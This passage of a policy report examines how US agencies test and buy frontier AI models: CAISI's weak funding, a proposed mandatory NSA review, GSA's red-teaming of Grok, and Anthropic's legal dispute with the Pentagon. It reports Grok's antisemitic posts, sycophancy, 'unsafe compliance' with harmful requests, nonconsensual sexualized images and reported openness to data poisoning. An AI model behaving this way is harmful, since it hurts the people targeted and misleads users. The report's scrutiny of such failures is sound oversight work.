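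Another criticism is that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that independent, government-funded research centres assess the evaluations, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and would not depend on developers for money. An extra assessor would add time and cost, but it might catch technical errors the NSA missed.

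The government also has harsher options than the voluntary framework. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A developer that knows this may feel less free to refuse a test, even though the order describes testing as voluntary.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a one-page accord on what he called corporate "self-policing". Each company promised four layers of control:

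- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks the controls and fixes problems
- an independent external auditor
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the team and the auditor

The companies also promised to work to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the copy of the accord quoted in Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. This promise addresses one of the failures that a government customer has most reason to fear, an agent that exceeds its authorization. Similar words in an agency's contract would be an alignment condition, but in the accord they are voluntary and no payment depends on them. The signatories accepted only that it may make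 sense "over time" to turn their commitments into law.

The accord relies on auditors rather than government testers, and CAISI's remaining role is unclear. An auditor might learn more than CAISI about a company's daily practice, since it would look at controls as well as models. But the companies can limit what outside evaluators see, or stop using them. The administration has not explained how it will check that the companies keep their promises.

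### CAISI's condition in November 2026

CAISI had little money and unstable leadership as these tasks multiplied. The Associated Press reported on 8 November that the centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, lost the job of director in the spring after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now also serves as CAISI's acting director.

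CAISI had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. The GLM-5.2 assessment, released in July, was still the latest evaluation on the centre's page in late November. NIST has since announced guidance under the CAISSI name on how developers should prepare for incidents during training and evaluation, but buyers can't learn anything about a particular model from this kind of guidance.

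Two former officials, who asked for anonymity, told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think a closer connection to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both effects are possible, and the arrangement is too recent and informal to judge. Publishing findings regularly would make interference easier to detect.

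CAISI also lacks a secure legal basis, because the executive branch created it and Congress has never formally authorized it. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that a bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 would do so and would authorize $100 million a year for three years, ten times CAISI's current budget. Under the bill, the centre would evaluate AI systems and develop voluntary standards.

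### Should testing be mandatory?

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, want to replace voluntary access with a legal duty. Gottheimer announced their American AI Security Act on 18 September, and they introduced it on 10 November. As MeriTalk describes the bill, the Commerce Department would write regulations for covered models in coordination with the Pentagon, the NSA and others. The NSA, rather than CAISI, would carry out the reviews.

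A developer would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before first releasing it, and again before deploying it after a substantial change. It would also have to hand over information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension. The developer could generally deploy the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, but it could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

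The case for the bill applies even to careful developers. A company that voluntarily delays a release can lose customers to competitors that may be about to release similar models, even when everyone would be safer if all of them waited. A legal duty would apply to all of them equally. Gottheimer also argues that private testing organizations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace a government review.

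Defenders of voluntary access can point out that five leading developers signed up and have often given CAISI versions of their models without safeguards. The agreements can also change faster than a statute, which might define the models it covers by a measure that soon becomes obsolete. A 60-day review would also make customers wait longer for a product that may turn out to be safe. If the American lead over China is about eight months, as CAISI estimated in the spring, the review would last a quarter of that time, though the loss would be smaller because a developer can keep working on its next model during the review.

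A shortage of evaluators is a problem for both systems. An overstretched tester in a voluntary system examines fewer models or examines them less thoroughly, while under the bill it might miss the deadline and allow an untested model to be released. That default protects developers from endless delay, but it means the law would work only if Congress paid for enough staff. The NSA may be better able to cope than CAISI, but it is more secretive. Nolan reported that Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the rival FRONTIER Act, objected to the June order, arguing that oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Her objection applies to much of this bill too, although the Commerce Department would write the regulations.

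The evidence since 2024 suggests that the agreements' larger weaknesses are that test results stay private and that no one is required to act on them. These have been bigger problems than getting developers to sign. The American AI Security Act would address the lack of required action at the point of release, but it is less clear that it would do anything about the secrecy of the results.

The bill is far from becoming law. When MeriTalk reported on Gottheimer's 17 November speech, the bill had only been referred to two House committees, Energy and Commerce and Intelligence. It will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

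### Does a buyer have to read the results?

None of these measures requires an agency to read a CAISI result before it buys a model. As NIST has described them, the agreements give CAISI and other government evaluators access to models but do not require a developer to pass a test to win a contract. The June order tells officials to help agencies obtain covered frontier models as cybersecurity tools, where appropriate, but does not make this depend on the NSA's benchmark results. The accord does not address purchases, and the American AI Security Act would regulate a model's release to everyone rather than its suitability for a particular office.

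The China FIREWALL Act, the companion bill that Gottheimer announced on the same day, would ban Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. These restrictions would depend on where a model comes from, regardless of how it performed in a CAISI evaluation.

CAISI's findings may still reach buyers informally. Evaluators from other agencies take part in its tests, and it has agreed to help GSA evaluate models for the USAi platform. An agency could also, for example, require a supplier to share CAISI's report on the exact version it is offering and to consent to a further test inside the agency's system. Classification would limit what buyers could see. A civilian purchasing officer without a security clearance could not read the NSA's assessment of a model, even if the supplier had no objection.

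## Grok and the government's own tests before adoption

An agency can test a model itself before adopting it, without relying on CAISI. GSA did this in 2025 with the Grok models from Elon Musk's xAI. It then put Grok on its price list but kept it off USAi, its platform for trying out models. In February 2026 the Pentagon agreed to allow Grok on classified systems, despite reported warnings from its own specialists, GSA staff and the NSA.

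### How GSA approves a model

Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, described the procedure to FedScoop in August 2025 for its article *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate speech*. GSA approves models by family, so it assesses closely related models such as Grok 3 and Grok 4 together. A safety team runs them through evaluation sets that cover performance and possible harms, and red-teams them by attacking them to find weaknesses. The team then takes the results to a safety board, which judges whether the family meets its standards. Approving whole families saves work, but a new version can behave differently from earlier ones.

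The team varies the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. It first tests the model without one, then with an ordinary prompt, and then with what Whitman called a "negative system prompt", probably one meant to bring out bad behaviour. Comparing the results helps to find the cause of a fault. If a model insults people only when it has no system prompt, an agency may be able to solve this with a well-written one. If it also insults people with an ordinary prompt, the agency needs a different model or a fix from the developer.

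GSA accesses commercial models through cloud services, including Microsoft's Azure, where Grok 3 had become available. It could therefore study Grok 3 without the kind of agreement that CAISI needs for unreleased models. In the published interview, Whitman did not give a passing score or explain whether the board could approve a model for some uses and refuse it for others.

### The summer 2025 tests and the OneGov deal

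In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic and pro-Hitler remarks on Musk's social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". The cause appears to have been a new line in its system prompt telling it not to "shy away" from certain claims. xAI apologized and blamed a change to its code, and the line later disappeared. The same month, the Pentagon gave xAI one of its four frontier AI agreements.

GSA had already begun preparing to sell Grok. FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now* reported that the website of Carahsoft, a reseller, had an xAI service agreement marked "GSA Approved 6.26.25". GSA therefore seems to have approved xAI's terms of sale before its safety team had finished assessing Grok 3 and Grok 4. By mid-August Carahsoft had removed a reference to xAI's federal contract, and Grok was missing from USAi when GSA launched the platform. Wired had reported that xAI was about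 to get a discount deal like OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and that the plan collapsed after the July posts. GSA replied that a model's absence was not "a final determination".

Meanwhile, the safety team tried to reproduce the reported behaviour, looked for systematic bias and searched for the root cause. It gave its results to the office of GSA's chief data officer, which concluded that Grok 4 was usable within the team's guidelines, an unnamed GSA official said in FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*. The official did not mention the safety board, so it is unclear whether the board ever ruled on Grok.

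The 42-cent deal followed in September 2025 and covered Grok 4 and a cheaper version, Grok 4 Fast. Its 18-month term was the longest in the OneGov programme at the time. Josh Gruenbaum, the head of GSA's purchasing arm, said in the agency's announcement that widespread access to advanced models was "essential" to efficient government. More than 30 advocacy organizations had complained to the White House budget office that using Grok contradicted the administration's own campaign against ideological bias in AI.

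The test came before the deal and may well have made it possible. But GSA did not add Grok to USAi, because GSA's internal safety testing was still going on, according to Fast Company's *Trump administration has yet to implement Elon Musk's Grok on flagship AI app*. Agencies could therefore buy Grok from GSA's price list but could not first try it on USAi, the platform GSA had built for that purpose.

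It arguably makes sense for GSA to be more careful about USAi than about its price list, because it runs USAi and has to answer for what happens there. A place on the price list means only that GSA has agreed terms with a seller. But a purchasing officer in a small agency with no safety team of its own could easily take a GSA discount as a sign that GSA thought the model safe.

### The warnings

The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (27 February 2026) described concerns about Grok across the government. Most of its information on the reviews comes from unnamed sources.

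| Who reviewed Grok | When | Reported finding | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | November 2024 | Security concerns that other models, including Claude, did not raise | Unnamed people familiar with a classified review |
| The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office | Under Biden | Training data hard to trace, weak safeguards, too little red-teaming by xAI | Unnamed people |
| GSA's AI team | By February 2026 | A general tendency to comply with unsafe requests | Words quoted from the team's report; unnamed people on who received it |
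| The Pentagon's responsible AI team | Before February 2026 | Safety problems and doubts about fit with government ethics and standards | Unnamed people familiar with internal memos |
| Reviewers "in the government setting" | "Recent" | More open to data poisoning than other models | Unnamed people |

The GSA report is the best evidence, because the Journal quotes it. It found that Grok's failures "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations" and were not confined to rare cases. Unsafe compliance means doing what a user asks even when the request is harmful. According to Futurism's summary of the Journal article, GSA also considered Grok too sycophantic and too easy to manipulate, and the concerns reached Ed Forst, the agency's head. Public Citizen's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety* gives a similar account, but the group campaigns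 for the government to bar Grok. Both accounts rely on the Journal, so neither is independent confirmation.

An "unguarded" configuration is presumably one without a protective system prompt or filters. If so, the report may be compatible with GSA's September 2025 decision, since a system prompt can make an unsafe model acceptable. GSA has suggested prompts that government workers can use to instruct a chatbot to stay factual and nonpartisan and not to deceive users. But these prompts help only if someone uses them, and the July 2025 episode apparently began with a bad line in a system prompt. A model that depends heavily on its instructions is also a poor choice for an office that cannot control who writes them.

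Data poisoning can begin long before an agency buys the model. An adversary plants false or slanted material where a developer is likely to collect training data. If the model learns from it, the error can appear months later in an answer to someone who has never seen that material. For example, a foreign government might publish hundreds of pages that understate the range of its missiles, and an analyst's AI assistant might then repeat the wrong figure. The Journal gives no numbers for Grok's weakness and does not describe the test. The earlier complaint that xAI's data was hard to trace makes the claim more worrying, because a buyer that cannot trace the data has little chance of finding planted material.

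The NSA's review is the hardest to weigh. The agency has access to classified threat information that GSA lacks, and its conclusion reportedly deterred some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok. But the review took place before xAI released Grok 3 or Grok 4, so its findings may no longer apply. It is also secret, and outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has repeated it.

Some officials also saw a use for Grok in war games because they judged it good at imitating an adversary. A model that readily adopts a hostile role could help officers prepare for a real opponent, but the same readiness would be dangerous in a system that acts on requests from the public.

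### The Pentagon's decision

Under Biden, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office declined to pursue any use of Grok, but in July 2025 the same office awarded xAI its contract. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Grok would go live inside the department that month. Michigan Public's *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* (2026) reported that he spoke days after Grok had provoked an international scandal by generating sexualized images of people without their consent. Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok, and Britain's online safety regulator had opened an investigation.

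The agreement on classified systems followed in February. It covers systems used for sensitive intelligence analysis, weapons development and battlefield operations, according to News' *Pentagon, Musk's xAI reach agreement to use Grok in classified systems* (2026), which relays an Axios report based on a defense official. xAI accepted the all-lawful-uses clause that Anthropic had refused. Claude had until then been the only frontier model on those systems, so the Pentagon had a strong reason to want an alternative quickly. The Journal's opening paragraphs, quoted in Political Wire's *Agencies Raise Alarms About Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026), report that the warnings about Grok came before the decision.

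Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, resigned about two weeks before the Journal's article. People familiar with the matter said he left partly because safety had become an afterthought in the department's rush to expand AI. Johnson did not confirm this. He referred the Journal to a post in which he praised his team and wrote that it had faced "impossible situations".

Officials avoided the details in their replies. Gruenbaum said that GSA had evaluated xAI's models through "a comprehensive internal review process" and would "keep it on schedule", presumably referring to the Multiple Award Schedule. Sean Parnell, a Pentagon spokesman, called xAI a "national champion" and said the department looked forward to using Grok. xAI and Musk did not respond to the Journal.

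Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, wrote to Hegseth on 15 March 2026 with ten questions and requests. She asked for a copy of the agreement and for the Pentagon's communications with xAI, GSA and the NSA. She also asked whether the department had required xAI to fix the problems the reviews had found, and whether it had put Grok through the normal test and evaluation process for defense purchases. Her office wrote in *Warren Raises Questions About Pentagon Granting Classified Access to Elon Musk's Grok* (2026) that it was still unclear what assurances xAI had given. Warren set a deadline of 30 March, but it is unclear whether Hegseth replied.

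Grok and ChatGPT became available on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI portal, on 31 August 2026. The portal is open to about 3 million military and civilian workers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT and Grok*). Both products have clearance at Impact Level 5 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). This is the Pentagon's highest security level for cloud systems that hold sensitive but unclassified data. The clearance indicates that the system Grok runs on is secure enough for such data, but it does not address GSA's concern about unsafe compliance, because a model on a well-protected server can still do something harmful when a user asks.

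Civilian agencies seem to have been less interested. The Star's *Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* (2026) reported little enthusiasm for Grok in the federal government by May 2026. Vineet Jain, who runs the software company Egnyte, took this as a sign that the model lacked the security that agencies need. Jain was an outsider, and agencies may have had other reasons, such as satisfaction with a rival product.

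### CAISI's help for GSA

On 18 March 2026, three weeks after the Journal's article, CAISI and GSA signed an agreement to improve the testing of models on USAi. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science in federal procurement through USAi* (2026), CAISI promised to help GSA and other agencies develop ways to evaluate performance, security and functionality in "real-world user workflows". They planned guidelines for assessing models before deployment and tools for measuring how well they work afterwards.

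MeriTalk's Hansen reports that CAISI will choose benchmarks and interpret the results, do hands-on tests in federal offices, and write checklists with GSA that other agencies can use. A small agency may be unable to hire a red team, but its staff could follow a good checklist. Tests in a real workflow would also cover the agency's own instructions and permissions.

NIST gave no date for the guidelines or tools, and it is unclear whether the partners have released any. CAISI's small budget may have slowed the work. The announced agreement does not require agencies to use the guidelines or reject a model that performs badly. GSA described its aim as helping agencies to "adopt AI faster, more securely, and with greater confidence". GSA has separately drafted a contract clause on benchmarks, which could make the consequences of a result more serious.

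### What Congress requires of the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies

Congress passes a defense policy law every year. The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), which became law on 18 December 2025, also contains that year's Intelligence Authorization Act. Several of its sections require officials to assess AI or protect it from attack:

| Section | Duty | Deadline |
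|---|---|---|
| 1512 | Pentagon policy on the security of AI systems | Mid-June 2026; report by 31 August 2026 |
| 1533 | Pentagon team to oversee the assessment of models | 1 June 2026 |
| 1533 | Pentagon organizations to lead on particular applications | 1 January 2027 |
| 1533 | Standard framework for assessing models | 1 June 2027 |
| 1533 | Assessment of all major AI systems | 1 January 2028 |
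| 6602 | Intelligence agencies to track and evaluate the AI they buy or build | None |
| 6603 | Testing standards for models in the intelligence agencies | None |

Section 1533 is the most important for a case like Grok's. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (AGORA, 2025) requires the framework to contain performance standards, test procedures, security requirements and rules on compliance with ethical principles. The Pentagon must match the level of assessment to the risk of the use and set out how it can rely on other agencies' assessments. This could eventually make it harder to overlook a GSA report.

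A system counts as "major" if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, it supports military operations or other department functions, and it is part of, or materially affects, a computer system whose compromise would do serious damage. Grok on GenAI.mil probably qualifies. If it does, the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess it, 16 months after opening it to 3 million people. The Pentagon must brief Congress within 30 days of completing each step, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon set up the team on time.

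Section 1512 requires a security policy that addresses attacks on AI systems, namely data poisoning and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), according to Legis1. It also requires a report, which was due the day Grok went live on GenAI.mil. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) summarizes the requirements. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has completed either document.

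In section 6602, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025), Congress requires the head of each intelligence agency to evaluate AI for "efficacy, safety, fairness, transparency, accountability, appropriateness, lawfulness, and trustworthiness". The section also provides for model contract terms, but these deal mainly with data rights and competition, and agency heads only have to consider them.

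Section 6603 requires the intelligence agencies' chief AI officer to set testing standards in proportion to risk, as well as standards for secure computing environments in which agencies can test models "prior to acquisition" (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*). These environments make it easier to test models before purchase, but the section does not expressly require a test for each purchase. Congress also specified that the new provisions do not authorize an official to tell a supplier to alter a model to favour a particular viewpoint. An agency that finds political bias in a model may therefore need to be careful about how it asks for a correction.

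The laws for fiscal 2027 are unfinished. The House passed its defense bill on 22 July 2026, eight days after a Senate vote to begin debate failed, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Negotiators are working on a final version, Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform* reported.

The House bill would create a Pentagon programme (section 1501 in the subcommittee text published by the House Armed Services Committee) to record and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities, including those that arise in testing and procurement. Such a record might keep a warning like the one from Johnson's team from being lost when its author leaves. Section 1512 of the same text (unrelated to the 2026 section with that number) would set up a framework to speed the approval and deployment of models on the Pentagon's AI platforms,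 as MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* explains. The two provisions could conflict if faster approval leaves less time for tests, though a standard process might also remove delays unrelated to safety.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill reported in May, would give the Director of National Intelligence 60 days to review the policies on AI in intelligence for lethal targeting. Section 701 would set up a three-year pilot in which the NSA warns AI suppliers about foreign threats, including tampering with training data. These warnings could help xAI or another developer detect data poisoning, but taking part would not certify a company's system, and the NSA could not use the pilot to set standards. Section 711 would prohibit certain AI models on intelligence systems.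 The House Intelligence Committee has approved its own bill, according to Vance's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* (2026).

### Does anyone have to act on a failed test?

GSA decides which models USAi offers, so it can keep a model off the platform after a bad test result. The Journal reported that officials had recently been told to add xAI's logo to the site even though Grok was still unavailable there. But Grok stayed on the price list despite the concerns about it, and those concerns did not bind any other agency. At the Pentagon, a negative NSA review discouraged some offices but left others free to go ahead.

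In *The Case for Suspending Grok's Federal Deployment*, J.B. Branch of Public Citizen argues that agencies already have a duty to suspend Grok until they have completed a full review. He bases this on the White House budget office's instructions to agencies to assess risks before deployment, keep evaluating AI afterwards, and stop using it if they cannot reduce the risks enough. A suspension would need no new law and would not assume that xAI had done anything wrong. Branch responds to the objection that every model has flaws by arguing that flaws in other models do not excuse Grok's failures.

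Branch makes a good case that agencies have the power to suspend Grok, but a weaker one that they have a duty to. His main evidence is that Grok produced sexualized images of women and children for the public, which is strong evidence of how careful xAI is but weaker evidence about a text assistant that an agency has set up for its own staff. The guidance also lets the agency decide whether it has reduced a risk enough, so the officials who want the tool can usually conclude that it has. The budget office's rules are looser for national security systems, which would include the Pentagon's most serious uses of Grok.

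Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told senators that the consequences for selling the government an inaccurate model were "pretty harsh". Lawfare objected that the administration had not imposed any and that the public could not see the results of whatever tests agencies had run on the government versions of these models.

There are reasons not to disqualify a model for every failed test. A model that fails without a system prompt may be safe with one, an old result may not apply to a new version, and a model that is unfit for benefits claims may still be useful in a war game. A less drastic rule would let officials override a bad result if they explained why in writing. The Biden framework for national security agencies worked roughly this way for high-impact uses, and it seems to have been formally in force when the Pentagon made its agreement with xAI in February 2026.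 But it governed how agencies used a model, not the agreement to buy it.

The 2026 defense law treats foreign models much more strictly. Section 1532 bars the Pentagon from acquiring or using AI from DeepSeek and certain other foreign sources, subject to case-by-case waivers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Section 1533 requires the Pentagon to assess its major systems but not to stop using those that do badly.

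## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over usage limits

On 27 February 2026, the day the Wall Street Journal published officials' warnings about Grok, the Pentagon moved to exclude Anthropic from defense work. It did so because Anthropic had refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, not because Claude had failed a test. Lethal autonomous warfare roughly means using weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. The government declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. A federal judge in California struck down one designation in August, but a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September, and it remains in force.

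### From a $200 million agreement to an ultimatum

Anthropic and the Pentagon had a good relationship at first. The Pentagon's counterintelligence and security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, whose account of these events is largely undisputed. In June 2025, GSA and the Pentagon cleared Claude for sensitive unclassified work at the highest level of cloud security. The agreement worth up to $200 million followed in July.

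Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was already looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited the two disputed uses. The Pentagon recorded no supply-chain concern about the company before March 2026.

The dispute started when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept an all-lawful-uses clause that would also cover contractors and subcontractors. The district court dates this demand to fall 2025. Anthropic dates it to September, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

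On 9 January 2026, a few months after the demand on Anthropic, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made it general policy. In his AI strategy memorandum, he told officials to put "any lawful use" language into all of the department's contracts for AI services. In the same passage, he promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism" about responsible AI. xAI accepted such a clause in February, and GSA later drafted a similar licence for civilian purchases.

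Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, exchanged draft contract language by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, from December until early March. They stayed polite in private, but the disagreement also reached the press. Amodei published a long essay in January calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and newspapers quoted Hegseth as saying he would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

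Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions.

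Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have barred a company that makes military uniforms from using Claude for its accounting. The government later conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to order such a boycott.

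### Two designations and two fears

Anthropic received the formal notices on 4 March. One relied on section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which Congress passed in 2010 to protect the Pentagon's national security systems. The other relied on section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under the 2018 act, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March, one there and one in California.

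Michael set out the Pentagon's reasons for the section 3252 designation in a four-page memorandum written one business day after Hegseth's announcement. He argued that Anthropic's contract terms restricted lawful operations and so gave the company an "operational veto". He also feared sabotage, writing that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle, and that the model might contain "hidden biases or backdoors".

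Signing the Pentagon's clause would have removed the first danger but not the second, because a saboteur could sign it too.

Michael's own conduct fits the first fear much better. On 4 March, after the designation, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers also told the California court that the section 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a national security system, though the Pentagon could forbid this separately. But a department that seriously expected Anthropic to poison its models would surely have worried about the code those models wrote.

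### Why the Pentagon wanted no exceptions

Voters can remove a president and Congress can change what the military may lawfully do, but neither has a say in a company's usage policy. If that policy rules out lawful operations, the company has taken over part of a public decision. The principle that protects Anthropic's two limits, which many people may like, would also protect a developer that refused to let its model help defend a particular ally. Amodei accepted some of this, writing that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

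Usage restrictions are harder to work under in war, because someone has to decide quickly whether they apply. Suppose a model is helping to defend a ship against a swarm of drones, and the attack becomes too fast for a person to approve each shot. The officer in charge has no time to discuss with the supplier what counts as autonomous warfare. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders proposed something close to this in December 2025, when they told him the department would have to call the company for an exception. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy and this offer.

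Dependence on one supplier adds to the danger, because Claude was the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems until early 2026 and there was no tested substitute if Anthropic and the department fell out. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that the California ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a "mission-critical" supplier keeps control over lawful uses. He agrees with Judge Lin that an appeal to national security should not end judicial review. MeriTalk quotes Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, as saying in April that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company".

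### Why Anthropic kept two

On weapons, Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough. Amodei told Michael in January that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that he was not second-guessing how the department ran its operations. A clause allowing all lawful uses does not address this problem, because the law permits many things that a particular model does badly.

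Anthropic's main argument about surveillance was that the law had not kept up with AI. Amodei wrote that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, an agency might lawfully hold location records, purchase histories and public posts about millions of people. When analysts had to read these records themselves, most people escaped scrutiny because reading them all took too much labour. A model could use the same records to profile everyone in them, and the agency might not have broken any rule.

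The restrictions also gave Anthropic less control than the word "veto" suggests. Anthropic could not switch off a deployed model or see how the Pentagon used it, so if an officer had broken the usage policy in an emergency, the model would have kept working, though a contract dispute might have followed. The Pentagon could also switch to another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it do so.

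Anthropic has a stronger claim to special knowledge in its argument about weapons than in its argument about surveillance. A developer may well know better than a general how often its model misidentifies a target. It has no such expertise in how much surveillance a democracy should allow, although Anthropic's warning that Claude might collect too much was a technical one. A company can still decline to sell a product for a purpose it thinks is wrong, as long as the customer remains free to buy from someone else.

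The disagreement over reliability was also easier to resolve than the one over surveillance. The two sides could in principle have agreed to let the Pentagon use a Claude model in an autonomous weapon only after that model had passed a specified test. Anthropic would have given up its permanent prohibition, and the Pentagon would have accepted a limit based on evidence rather than Anthropic's consent. A test could not have settled the surveillance dispute, because a model that profiles people accurately may worry critics more than one that does it badly.

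### Judge Lin's ruling

Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August. She did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude, and it remained free to choose any supplier as long as it did not use the designation to punish one.

Judge Lin based her reading of section 3252 on the law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which is the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. She concluded that this refers to covert acts, such as hidden malicious code. Anthropic had stated its terms openly and argued for them in public. She reasoned that if stubbornness in a negotiation made a supplier an adversary, the definition would place no limit on the secretary.

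She also found that the Pentagon had skipped safeguards that Congress and its own regulations required. The secretary must determine that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available and tell Congress which alternatives he considered. In his notices, Hegseth asserted that no such measure was available but didn't discuss any alternative, such as ending the contract. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time.

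The First Amendment forbids the government to retaliate against a company for speaking on matters of public concern, and Judge Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for the measures. Her best evidence was Michael's memorandum, which said that the risk had grown because Anthropic was using the negotiations for publicity and behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She also held that the government had denied Anthropic due process by giving it no warning and no chance to answer. Given a warning, Anthropic could quickly have shown that the fear of remote interference was mistaken.

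Some of Judge Lin's other evidence is weaker. Hegseth considered using the Defense Production Act, which would treat Anthropic as essential, days before he called it a threat. She thought this was contradictory, but a supplier can be both, because the more the military depends on a model, the more harm the supplier can do by withholding it. The government's later interest in Anthropic's Mythos model is harder to explain. Lin cited news reports that the NSA had begun to deploy Mythos by April, and the government gave her no evidence of why it would work so closely with a suspected saboteur.

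### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The refusal kept Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts for the next few months, but the company could work for other agencies.

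Anthropic's lawyer argued at the May hearing that a department dissatisfied with a model could just not buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The court ruled 2–1 against Anthropic on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

Section 4713, the 2018 law, is worded slightly differently from section 3252, and much of the case depended on the difference. It refers to the risk that a person, rather than an adversary, may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" implies ill intent when it appears alongside these other terms, but the majority disagreed. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the majority as defining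 "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow". On this reading, the law depends on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it." CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but its quotations from the opinion are consistent with other accounts.

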